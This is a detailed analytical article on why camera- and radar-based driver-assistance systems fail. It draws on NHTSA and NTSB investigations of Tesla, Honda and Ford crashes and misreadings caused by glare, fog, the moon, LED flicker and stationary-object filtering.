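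In 2024, Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert yellow instead of red and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still responded. A driver who is looking out of the window can miss a silent message, so the change could have delayed drivers' reactions even where the classifier worked. It is not public whether any of the nine drivers received the new version.

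Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the Rimrock crash and one day after it submitted the crash report to NHTSA. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the work, though NHTSA does not say so. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed.

Press accounts gave the word "affect" more certainty than it has. Newsday (2026) wrote that the three crashes would not have occurred with the new software, but Electrek concluded that Tesla had conceded its fix would not have helped in most of the crashes. An earlier warning could "affect" a crash without preventing it, by letting the driver brake and hit the vehicle ahead more slowly. The word also comes from Tesla's own analysis, whose method is not public.

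If the updated software processed the images from the other six crashes and detected no problem, either the update is still weak or the images were better than the investigation assumes. In the second case, FSD missed a vehicle in a usable image, and the cause was learned rather than optical. NHTSA seems to favour the first explanation, since its concerns cover the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

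### The letter of 2 July 2026 as a list of evidence

NHTSA's information request to Tesla contains 24 numbered questions. The table lists those that would most help an investigator tell an optical cause from a learned one. The due dates include the extension NHTSA granted in August.

| Request | What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could settle | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A technical description of photon counting, with tests in reduced visibility | Whether the object was lost in the sensor or in later processing | 23 September |
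| 4 | Everything behind the internal document "Radar Saves Us" | What Tesla knew about the limits of cameras | 23 September |
| 5 | Validation before and after the 2021 move to cameras alone | Whether removing radar made detection worse | 23 September |
| 7 | Time from fog or glare coming into view to recognition, alert and disengagement | Where a late warning lost its time | 12 August |
| 8 | Farthest detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the optics or the model sets the limit | 12 August |
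| 9 | Video, logs, software version and alerts for each crash | The verdict on each crash | 23 September |
| 15 | Training data, thresholds and error counts for both Vision Failsafe versions | Whether the missed warning was learned or a design rule | 12 August |
| 16 | Changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with their side effects | Whether Tesla traded missed hazards for a smoother ride | 23 September |

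The distances in request 8 are the most direct test of the optical explanation, because NHTSA also asked for the fog's density or the visibility range, which lets an investigator compare Tesla's figures with the physics. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, a vehicle at 30 metres keeps about 40% of its contrast. If FSD did not detect vehicles in such fog until they were 30 metres away, the model would be a likelier limit than the fog. If it detected them at 90 metres, there would be little room for improvement.

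NHTSA has asked Tesla how many of the training, validation and test examples for the Vision Failsafe classifiers show fog, glare and airborne dust. It also asked for the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and ten randomly selected images of each condition that triggers the function. Random selection keeps Tesla from picking only clear examples. Very few pictures of dust in a large training set would point to a learned cause for a missed warning in dust. The classification counts would be more useful if Tesla broke them down by condition, which the letter does not explicitly require.

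In Request 9 of its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection and the system's response, or to explain why it can't tell. This is close to asking for a replay test. Tesla might not be able to answer for a car that saved only processed, compressed video, because the sensor's original counts can't be recovered from that video and rerunning the new software on it would not test the feature. The letter's list of video and logs does not mention raw frames or exposure settings.

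NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, even if the system disengaged just before impact. Evidence of poor visibility can come from the car, from a later assessment or from a consumer's allegation.

The definition of reduced visibility also makes it harder to classify the causes of these crashes. The condition must be one the car can't clear, and it must keep the system from "properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead", so whether visibility counts as reduced depends partly on the model. The same thin haze can meet the definition for a poorly trained detector but not for a better one. This is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether a car warns its driver in time, because the driver needs the warning whichever part of the system is weak. But a crash's inclusion on NHTSA's list doesn't prove that light hid the object.

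The definition leaves out darkness that headlights can clear, although darkness can also cause an optical failure. The nine crashes therefore provide little evidence of how FSD performs on unlit roads. *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that Musk acknowledged in writing that small animals on dark roads are hard for the cameras to identify. The definition does not specify whether headlights "clear" the darkness around an animal at the edge of their beam.

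NHTSA's request also lists 15 examples of Tesla's public statements. They include a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's reply to someone who had said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asked whether each statement accurately described FSD's design and its performance in testing. If Tesla says yes, it can hardly argue that the system wasn't built for glare. If it says no, it acknowledges a limit, and NHTSA can ask why the software let drivers use FSD beyond it.

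### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Request 4 concerns Tesla's decision to remove the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, which made camera failures matter more. Tesla announced the change in May 2021, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. The article reports that engineers had warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It also reports that he later acknowledged in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. These claims rest on earlier press reports, not on anything NHTSA has published.

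Musk continues to defend relying on cameras alone. The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports that competitors and many experts doubt cameras are reliable enough in poor visibility. Newsday reports that other driverless cars add sensors such as lidar, which costs more and which Musk has called unnecessary.

The argument for his position is stronger than the crashes alone suggest. Cameras capture lane markings, signs, colours and shapes that radar can't. Radar also produces false echoes, and a car that brakes for each of them is dangerous. Tesla said that in the Williston crash its radar software ignored anything that looked like an overhead sign, to avoid this kind of braking. When two sensors disagree, the software needs a written or trained rule to choose between them, and a bad rule can discard the better measurement. A maker that believes it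 can train cameras to cope with nearly everything has some reason to avoid that problem.

The case for radar is strongest in glare, since sunlight doesn't blind it, and fog barely weakens its signal. The additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers involved a vehicle ahead in the same lane, which is the target automotive radar detects best. In 2016 Tesla told NHTSA that its warning and braking system, which then used radar and camera together, was designed to detect slow, braking and stopped vehicles travelling in the same direction. Radar would have been less certain to help at Rimrock, because a pedestrian returns a much weaker echo than a car.

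Putting the old radar back might not have prevented any of these crashes. Tesla's earlier cars braked automatically only when radar and camera agreed, so a blinded camera would have prevented braking even if the radar had detected the obstacle clearly. The software would have to use radar alone when the camera's view is poor, and so would need a way to detect poor visibility. Radar could help with that too. If radar detects a solid object 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the disagreement is a reason to warn the driver.

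During NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, Tesla handed over a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency wrote that it appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of what cameras alone can't do. *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (Electrek, 2026) interprets the agency's request as directed at the removal of radar. The document's contents are not public, however, and *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* (Playtech, in Romanian) cautions that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario.

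The test results in request 5 would be better evidence than the title. FSD now relies only on cameras, but many of the older cars in the investigation were built with radar, so Tesla may have measured the same cars in fog and glare before and after the software stopped using it. Such a comparison would be imperfect, because a software update usually changes more than one thing, but it would be closer to a controlled test of what radar contributed than anything available outside the company.

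### Tesla's reply and the verdicts

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply or risk fines of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. A week before the deadline, it asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, saying it needed time to locate and compile the material. NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers on detection distances and the Vision Failsafe data were still due on 12 August, while Tesla had until 23 September to answer the requests on photon counting, radar and the individual crashes.

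No public version of either set of answers appears to exist as of October 2026. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records an earlier case in which Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response and no public version was available. The investigation has not led to a recall, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described it as active in October. NHTSA aims to complete an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would put the end in September 2027.

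An optical cause is likely in at least some of the nine crashes, based on the published evidence. NHTSA, which has seen more of the data than anyone outside Tesla, describes conditions that impaired the cameras, and the physics of glare and fog makes that plausible. The footage from Rimrock supports this for one crash. Confidence should be moderate, because nobody has reported a replay of any of the nine. The three crashes that Tesla's update may have affected are best classed provisionally as mixed, because clear air would probably have prevented them, and a trained classifier that detected the poor view early enough for the driver to act might have too.

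The other six remain undetermined. NHTSA has not named the three, so the Rimrock crash could belong to either group. The glare in the published footage makes an optical cause likely there, but the clip may differ from the data the network received. If that data showed the pedestrian as a faint but measurable shape, the failure was at least partly learned. If the pixels around her were saturated, no detector could have found her in those frames, and the faults would instead be the exposure, the missing warning and the speed the car maintained.

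## The moon, billboards and traffic lights misread

On 23 July 2021, Tesla owner Jordan Nelson posted a video on Twitter in which his car's screen showed a yellow traffic light when the only thing in the sky ahead was a yellow moon. Unlike in the crashes in glare and fog, there was little doubt about what was there to see. In the post, which Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduces, Nelson told Elon Musk that the car "wanted to keep slowing down".

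The clip lasts 23 seconds and shows the view through the windscreen and the car's screen, according to NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Features Mistakes Moon For Traffic Light* (2021). Udayavani's *Tesla’s Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) describes a yellow signal that appears on the screen, seems to approach and pass the car, and is replaced by another. Jalopnik calls the moon "low-hanging", while Udayavani describes it as far away and high in the sky. NDTV reports that the car slowed, but Nelson wrote only that it wanted to, so he may have overridden it. Tesla does not appear to have answered him publicly.

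### Signs, logos and a truckload of signals

Other Tesla owners have reported similar mistakes. In the Business Insider article *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, Levin mentions cars fooled by billboards and Burger King signs. One car treated a Burger King sign as a stop sign, and the chain used an owner's footage in a 2020 advertisement. The billboard mistake is easier to understand because the billboard carried a picture of a stop sign. Another driver's video, from 2021, shows a Tesla behind a truck loaded with unconnected traffic lights, which the car's screen displayed as a stream of signals. All of these cases rest on what owners filmed or reported, without the cars' logs.

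SoraNews24 (2018), an English-language site about Japan, reported that the sign readers in some Honda cars made a similar mistake there, displaying a "no entry" symbol near branches of the ramen chain Tenkaippin. It reproduced drivers' posts from December 2017 and September 2018, so the error was not limited to one car or one day. The chain's logo is a red disc with a white brush stroke across it, and the Japanese "no entry" sign is a red disc with a white bar.

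According to Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System*, the camera looks for four types of sign: speed limit, stop, no entry, and no crossing into the oncoming lane to overtake. The system shows the signs it detects on the instrument panel or a head-up display, so if it misreads a logo, the driver sees a false symbol. Without many training examples of red discs that are not signs, a model that sorts signs into so few types will tend to label such a disc as the most similar type.

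Honda warns owners in *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* that the system may misread or miss a sign. The environmental conditions it lists are all optical, including low sun, strong reflected light, darkness, bad weather, sudden changes in brightness and spray from the vehicle ahead. None of these applies to a well-lit restaurant sign on a clear day.

### What a single frame leaves out

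The moon is easy to recognise in Nelson's video, but he filmed it with his own camera, so the clip doesn't prove what the car's cameras recorded. The false detection is itself some evidence, because the car could hardly have drawn a yellow signal in the direction of the moon unless its cameras had recorded a yellow disc there. When a system misses an object, such as the trailer at Williston, investigators have no such evidence that the cameras recorded it.

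The pixels of the disc alone may not have been enough to tell the moon from a lamp. The moon looks about half a degree wide, as does a 30-centimetre signal lens from 33 metres away. A camera with 20 pixels per degree would record either as a disc about 10 pixels across. At night, the housing and pole of a real signal can be too dark to see, so both the signal and the moon appear as a yellow disc on a black background.

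The height of the disc in the image could have helped distinguish the moon from a traffic light. If a lens hangs five metres above the road and the camera sits 1.3 metres above it, the lens appears about six degrees above the horizon from 33 metres away. A moon at six degrees therefore matches an ordinary amber light in size and position. At 25 degrees, a lamp at that mounting height would be less than nine metres away and would look almost four times as wide as the moon. The disagreement between Jalopnik and Udayavani matters because mistaking a high moon for a lamp is a much worse error than mistaking a low one. The moon was full on the night of 23 to 24 July, and at 40 degrees north it would not have risen much above 25 degrees. The place and time of the drive would be enough to calculate its exact height.

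The best evidence would have been whether the disc grew as the car moved. At 45 mph, a car covers 10 metres in half a second. Over that distance, a traffic-light lens that started 33 metres away would grow from about 10 pixels to 15, while the moon would stay at 10, so a check for growth would have exposed the mistake within a second. The signals on Nelson's screen did appear to approach and pass, probably because the software estimated a distance for each detection, drew a signal at that spot on the road, and drew a new one after the car had gone past.

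However, a rule that discarded every disc that didn't grow would sometimes discard a real red light, which is more dangerous than slowing for the moon. When a car is waiting at a red light, the lamp doesn't grow at all in the camera image. At 150 metres, the lens is little more than two pixels wide, and driving 10 metres closer enlarges it by less than a fifth of a pixel. A map showing no junction ahead would also help, but it would be wrong wherever roadworks had temporary signals.

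In the other misreadings, the software lacked different information. A restaurant sign two metres wide at 100 metres looks as large as a 75-centimetre stop sign at 38 metres, so knowing the distance would help to tell them apart. Distance would help less with the truck, because the traffic lights it carried were real and as far away as they looked. The software had to work out that lights moving along the road on a flatbed don't control traffic. To reject the stop sign on the billboard, it had to recognise the frame around the picture.

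*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested six types of false perception in simulated cars crossing a junction without signals, with 9,661 simulations that included these errors and 8,695 that did not. Phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision, as did missed detections. The paper defines each type of error by its effect on the information that reaches the driving software, so the results show what a phantom object can do but not whether optics or training produced it.

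### How haze yellows the moon

When the moon is six degrees above the horizon, its light passes through about nine times as much air as when it is directly overhead. Over that path, even clean air scatters away about 86% of the blue light (450 nanometres) but only about 35% of the red (650 nanometres). A low moon therefore looks yellow or orange, and haze or smoke deepens the colour. The technology site Input described the moon in Nelson's video as bright yellow.

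The atmosphere may thus have contributed to the failure. If the same software would have ignored a white moon, the cause would be both optical and learned. Tesla could test this by replaying the recording with only the moon's disc recoloured white, but no such test has been published. Even if the software ignored the white moon, optics would explain only a small part of the failure, because haze didn't hide anything from the camera. The moon really was yellow, and yellow moons are common enough for a maker to include them in its training data.

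No official investigation of the moon case appears to exist. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry whose sources include Nelson's post and press articles. The verdict is based on a short video, the owner's description and the geometry above. This evidence supports a learned cause with fairly high confidence, but it doesn't show whether the network was trained on too few images of the moon or the tracker failed to detect that the disc never grew. The sign and logo cases also have a learned cause, and the Honda case is the best supported of them because separate drivers recorded it months apart.

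### Traffic lights that look unlit

A car's screen can also show the wrong signal, or none, because the camera missed the lamp's light. Many traffic lights use LEDs that flash too fast for people to notice. A simple LED lamp on a 50-hertz mains supply, for example, can flash 100 times a second. In bright daylight, a camera may expose each frame for a millisecond or less, and that exposure can fall entirely between two flashes.

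Suppose that a lamp flashes 100 times a second, so that each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, and that it is lit for 2 milliseconds of each cycle and dark for 8. If the exposures start at random moments, the share of frames in which the lamp looks completely unlit is

share of unlit frames = (dark time − exposure time) / cycle time

If a light is dark for 8 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle, a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure misses it in (8 − 1) / 10, or 70%, of frames. A 5-millisecond exposure misses it in 30% of frames, and an exposure of 8 milliseconds or more catches some light in every frame. To record the same brightness every time, the exposure must last a full 10-millisecond cycle.

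Using several frames in a row doesn't always solve the problem, because the camera and the lamp both run at regular rates. At 30 frames a second, the 1-millisecond exposures fall at three points of the lamp's cycle in turn, and at most one frame in three shows the lamp lit. At 25 frames a second, exactly four lamp cycles pass between frames, so the lamp looks lit in all of them or dark in all of them. If the lamp runs 0.1% fast, at 100.1 flashes a second, the exposures slowly drift through its cycle, and the lamp repeatedly looks dark for about seven seconds and then at least partly lit for about three. Software that stores the last lit frame for a second or two would cope at 30 frames a second, but not with these seven-second gaps at 25.

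This cause is optical. Unlike in the moon case, a person at the roadside sees a red light, but the lamp looks dark in the recorded frame.

The direct remedy is a longer exposure, but in daylight that saturates much of the picture. If the correct exposure is half a millisecond, one of 10 milliseconds collects 20 times as much light. The longer exposure also blurs the image in a turn. When the car rotates at 30 degrees per second, a camera with 20 pixels per degree smears the image by six pixels in 10 milliseconds, more than half the width of a lamp 33 metres away.

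Some camera sensors avoid this by pairing each sensitive pixel with a much less sensitive one, which can collect light for the whole cycle without filling up. Others split the exposure into short slices. Five slices of 0.2 milliseconds, starting 2 milliseconds apart, collect as much daylight as one exposure of 1 millisecond, and one of them always catches the lamp in the example, though the lamp looks only a fifth as bright as in a single exposure that fell entirely within a flash.

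An investigator who suspects flicker needs the exposure time and frame rate of the car's camera, and can measure the lamp's flashes at the junction afterwards. Dashcam footage is a poor substitute because a dashcam with a different exposure may show the lamp as dark when the car's own camera recorded it as red, or the reverse.

### Red lights run under Full Self-Driving

One car slowed down for the moon, but misreading a signal can also send a car into cross traffic. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. The incidents include cars running red lights, entering opposing lanes and going straight from a turn-only lane.

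NHTSA listed 18 complaints and one media report alleging that a Tesla failed to stay stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully, or failed to detect the signal's true state and show it on the screen. NHTSA did not count these allegations separately, so the number of wrong or missing displays is not public. It also found six crash reports in which a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries.

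At least some of the cars stopped completely before driving into the junction, and owners' complaints describe the same sequence. One owner's 2025 Model Y waited at a red light to turn left and then drove through it (vindecoder.site's copy of the complaint, *NHTSA ODI #11651551* (2025)). Another owner reported in January 2026, after NHTSA had compiled its list, that the car stopped for a red turn signal and then accelerated while cross traffic was flowing (vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11709468* (2026)).

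A car that stops at a red light and sets off before it changes may have read the light correctly and then lost track of it, or responded to a green light meant for the next lane. It may also have stopped for some other reason, or moved while still reading the signal as red. Only the car's own records can show which happened.

Owners' evidence seldom shows what the software recognised. One driver wrote that dashcam footage confirmed that FSD had failed to recognise a red signal (vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11656974*), but such footage can confirm only that the light was red and that the car went. Another owner, whose car braked in the middle of a turn on a green arrow, attributed the braking to bright sun shining on the signal (vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11720989* (2026)). This is plausible, since sunlight reflecting off a lens can make an unlit lamp look lit, but nobody has published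 a test of it. Reuters (2025) reported a Houston driver's complaint that FSD missed signals, passing reds and stopping at greens. Errors in both directions suggest misread signals more than a planner biased towards going.

Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. An unusual layout or an error in the car's map would explain this better than random flicker or passing glare, though the signals there could face a low sun at certain hours. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at the junction, but has not described the fix. A description would help to identify the cause.

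By December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its questions, the total had grown to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025)). Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but it repeatedly asked for more time. In January it told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. In February it received an extension to 9 March for video and vehicle data. Electrek (2026) described this extension as part of a pattern of delays. In the latest public filing, dated 20 March, NHTSA let Tesla deliver its crash timelines in stages until 17 April (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026)).

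NHTSA has not published a finding, although its eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation passed in June 2026. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, written in or after October 2026, mentions the investigation but doesn't report an upgrade or a closure.

### Telling a misreading from a wrong decision

In request 5, NHTSA asks Tesla for nearly everything an investigator would need to classify a crash at a red light. For each crash, Tesla must supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include the signal state the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the screen showed the driver and what the car planned to do. The table shows how these records would distinguish the causes when a car runs a red light.

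| Lamp in the camera's frames | Signal state in the log | Car's plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or washed out | None or wrong | Go | Optical |
| Clearly red | None or green | Go | Learned |
| Clearly red | Red, but assigned to another lane | Go | Learned, or design-rule if a written rule or the map made the assignment |
| Clearly red | Red, for this lane | Go | Wrong decision after a correct reading |
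| Clearly red | Red, for this lane | Stop | Fault in the controls, or the driver pressed the accelerator |

The first row is the hardest to establish. NHTSA didn't ask specifically for raw frames or exposure settings, either here or in its later letter on glare and fog. Without them, it may be hard to tell a lamp lost to flicker from one that video compression removed. For incidents without the agreed data, the March memo lets Tesla submit a written narrative instead, which would leave NHTSA with no record to check Tesla's account against.

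The middle rows also assume that the software reads the signal as a separate step. Tesla describes FSD as an end-to-end network, which may have no such step to log. In that case, an investigator could replay the recording with only the lamp's colour changed. If the planned path is the same for red and green, the network was not using that lamp and may have followed something else, such as the car in the next lane. If the planned path continues through a red light but stops when the lamp is made larger or brighter, the network probably misread the signal.

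Recordings of the car's screen have also become weaker evidence. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which replaces the drawn cars, lanes and objects with a realistic generated video of the surroundings. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe the change as replacing "all of the explicit model signals" with a single visualisation. Tesla says the network that drives the car also generates the video, so the picture may still reflect what the network has registered, but it can also fill in what a street usually looks like. Nelson's old display drew a distinct yellow signal, which proved that the software had detected one. With the new display, a car could slow for the moon while the screen showed an ordinary night sky.

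## Stopped vehicles, emergency lights and braking for nothing

A car that slows for something harmless, such as the moon, annoys its driver and at highway speed can be hit from behind. Manufacturers therefore design their systems not to brake for things that are probably harmless. This design can also make a car fail to brake for a fire engine parked in its lane with its lights flashing.

### Why radar software ignores things that stand still

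Radar measures how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) behind another doing 25, its radar records a closing speed of 5 metres per second for the car ahead and 30 for everything stationary, including guardrails, sign posts, drain covers, bridges and stopped cars. The moving car stands out from this background by its speed, but a stopped car has the same closing speed as the other stationary objects.

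The radar could tell them apart by position if it measured angles finely enough. Suppose it can't distinguish two objects less than 4 degrees apart. At 150 metres, 4 degrees spans about 10.5 metres, or nearly three lanes, so a sign on the shoulder and a car in the lane can merge into one echo. Height is just as hard to judge. At that distance, the underside of a bridge 5 metres above the road is less than 2 degrees above a bumper-mounted radar, and the angle doesn't reach 4 degrees until the bridge is about 64 metres away. Full braking from 67 mph takes about 67 metres, so by the time this radar can tell the bridge from a stopped car, it is too late to stop.

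Many makers deal with the problem by filtering out some or all echoes from things that have never moved. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a related rule in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even if the sensors have detected it. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and the danger that sudden braking poses to the traffic behind. This is clearly a design rule, because it discards a detection the car has already made.

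Ford's system classifies a vehicle as stationary only if its sensors have never detected it moving. A car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford therefore remains a target, but a car that had already stopped when the sensors first detected it is not treated as one. Drivers can watch such a system stop smoothly behind queues for months without learning about this exception for cars that were already stopped.

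### What a stricter threshold costs

A camera can distinguish a bridge from a lorry, so its detections could override the radar filter. But the camera's detector also makes mistakes, and engineers have to choose how confident the system must be before it brakes.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet of cars encounters 1,000 vehicles stopped in its lanes during a year. It also passes a million harmless objects that could be mistaken for a vehicle stopped in the lane, such as overhead signs and cars parked on the outside of a bend. The software gives each object a score from 0 to 1 and brakes if the score is above a threshold.

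| Threshold | Stopped vehicles missed | False brakings | Share of brakings that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 300 of 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

The stricter threshold prevents 990 false brakings but causes the system to miss 250 more vehicles. As with the visibility warnings, real hazards are so rare that even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes half of all brakings unnecessary.

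Requiring two sensors to agree has a similar effect. Suppose that camera and radar each detect 90% of stopped vehicles, each raise a false alarm for one in a thousand harmless objects, and make their mistakes independently. Among 1,000 stopped vehicles and a million harmless objects, a car that brakes only when both sensors agree would fail to brake for 190 of the vehicles and brake falsely about once. If it brakes when either sensor detects something, it would fail to brake for 10 and brake falsely about 2,000 times.

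The argument for requiring strong evidence before a Level 2 car brakes is that the driver can catch what the system misses, but nobody can prevent a false braking before it starts. This holds only while the driver is watching the road, and the evidence suggests that the drivers in the crashes below were not.

A missed vehicle can also have two causes. If the detector gives a fire engine a score of 0.7 and the threshold for braking is 0.9, the engineer's choice of threshold kept the car from braking, but a better-trained detector would have given the fire engine a higher score. An investigator needs the logged score and the threshold to see how much each cause contributed.

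### Culver City: a fire engine in the carpool lane

At 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged hit the back of a fire engine on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The crew had parked it diagonally across the carpool lane to attend to an earlier collision, and its emergency lights were on. Nobody was hurt.

According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Tesla had been following a large vehicle at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved to the right, which engineers call a cut-out. The cruise control then registered nothing ahead and accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. The system detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. Automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the car struck the fire engine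 at 31 mph.

The car had more room to stop than in the trailer crashes. Based on the recorded speeds, it was roughly 35 to 45 metres from the fire engine when the vehicle ahead moved away, and a car at 21 mph needs about 16 metres to stop, including a one-second reaction time. By the time the system detected the object, the car was about 7 metres away. Full braking then would have reduced the impact speed to around 22 mph.

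The NTSB made no finding about the sunlight. The sun's calculated position was about 17 degrees above the south-eastern horizon, and the freeway runs roughly south-east there, so in clear weather the camera would have faced a fairly low sun and the shaded side of the fire engine. Glare is possible, but investigators did not have the camera's data, so there is no evidence that it mattered.

As in the trailer crashes, emergency braking needed radar and camera to agree, and Tesla told the investigators that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The crash fit that description well except for its speed, though the manual said only that the car "may not" brake, not that it will not.

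In NHTSA's track tests after the Williston crash, a 2015 Tesla avoided most collisions with stopped, slow or braking vehicles ahead, so the system could respond to stopped vehicles. The record does not settle the cause of the Culver City crash. A radar filter, a camera network that didn't recognise a fire engine at an angle, glare, or the short time the software had to identify a newly revealed object could each explain it. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, had also found in preliminary tests of several makers' cars that the systems had difficulty with cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle.

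The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on the system, by an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving, and by his use of Autopilot against Tesla's guidance. The system detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of the 29 minutes that Autopilot was on, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds.

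### Mountain View: a worn line and a crash cushion

Two months later, on 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and crashed, killing its driver. The car entered the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit lane, and was travelling at 71 mph when it hit the crash attenuator at the end. An attenuator is a cushion that crumples to protect drivers from the concrete barrier behind it, but an earlier crash had crushed this one and nobody had replaced it.

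NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) traces the error to when the car turned left, 5.9 seconds and 560 feet (171 metres) before impact. Two seconds later it was fully inside the gore and no longer detected the car it had been following, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph. It gave no collision warning and did not brake.

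The sky was clear, and the sun was 26.5 degrees above the horizon and about 6 degrees to the left of the camera's direction. Investigators drove the same stretch four days later at about the same time of day. They found minor glare but could still see the lane lines. They could not determine how the sunlight had affected the camera.

The lane markings are a better explanation. The line between the Tesla's lane and the gore had worn away along the first half of the gore, while the line on the gore's far side was more prominent. Tesla's engineers surmised that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane or had identified the stronger line on the left. If the software treated the far line as the edge of the lane, it would steer the car into the gore, as happened here.

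Before the crash, the driver had texted a friend that Autopilot nearly drove him into the same barrier. The logs also show that on two earlier mornings, 27 February and 19 March, the car steered left at what appeared to be the same place, and he corrected it within two seconds each time. This repetition suggests a lasting cause, such as the worn line or the way the software read it. Glare is still possible, because he drove past at a similar hour each day and the sun would have been somewhere ahead of him on those mornings too. A test drive with the same software under cloud could have distinguished between the two.

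Human drivers also had trouble at this spot. The attenuator had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in its highway district, and a Toyota Prius travelling at over 75 mph had crushed it 11 days before the Tesla crash. The state later painted chevrons in the gore. Tesla told the NTSB that such markings would not have changed the car's behaviour with the software installed at the time, but might help newer versions tell a gore from a lane. This suggests that the earlier network had not learned to use chevrons, and supports a learned cause for the steering error. Confidence should be moderate, because the NTSB wrote that the exact reason is not known.

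The failure to brake had a different cause, a design rule like the one that kept Autopilot from braking for crossing trailers. Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to detect a crash attenuator, and NHTSA's tests used only vehicles as targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

Of the four Autopilot crashes that the NTSB had investigated by 2020, this is the only one in which the statement of probable cause begins with the car's error. The NTSB wrote that Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and that the driver then did not respond, probably because of a game on his phone and overreliance on the system. It also concluded that he would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been repaired.

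### Ford BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia

In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night, within nine days of each other. Both were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

A Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, killing the Honda's driver. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. In both crashes, as at Culver City, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped car moments earlier. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impact.

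Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed for a stationary vehicle even if the sensors had detected it. The owner's manual did not mention that limit. It said the collision warning and emergency braking worked for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, but warned that the systems had limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night.

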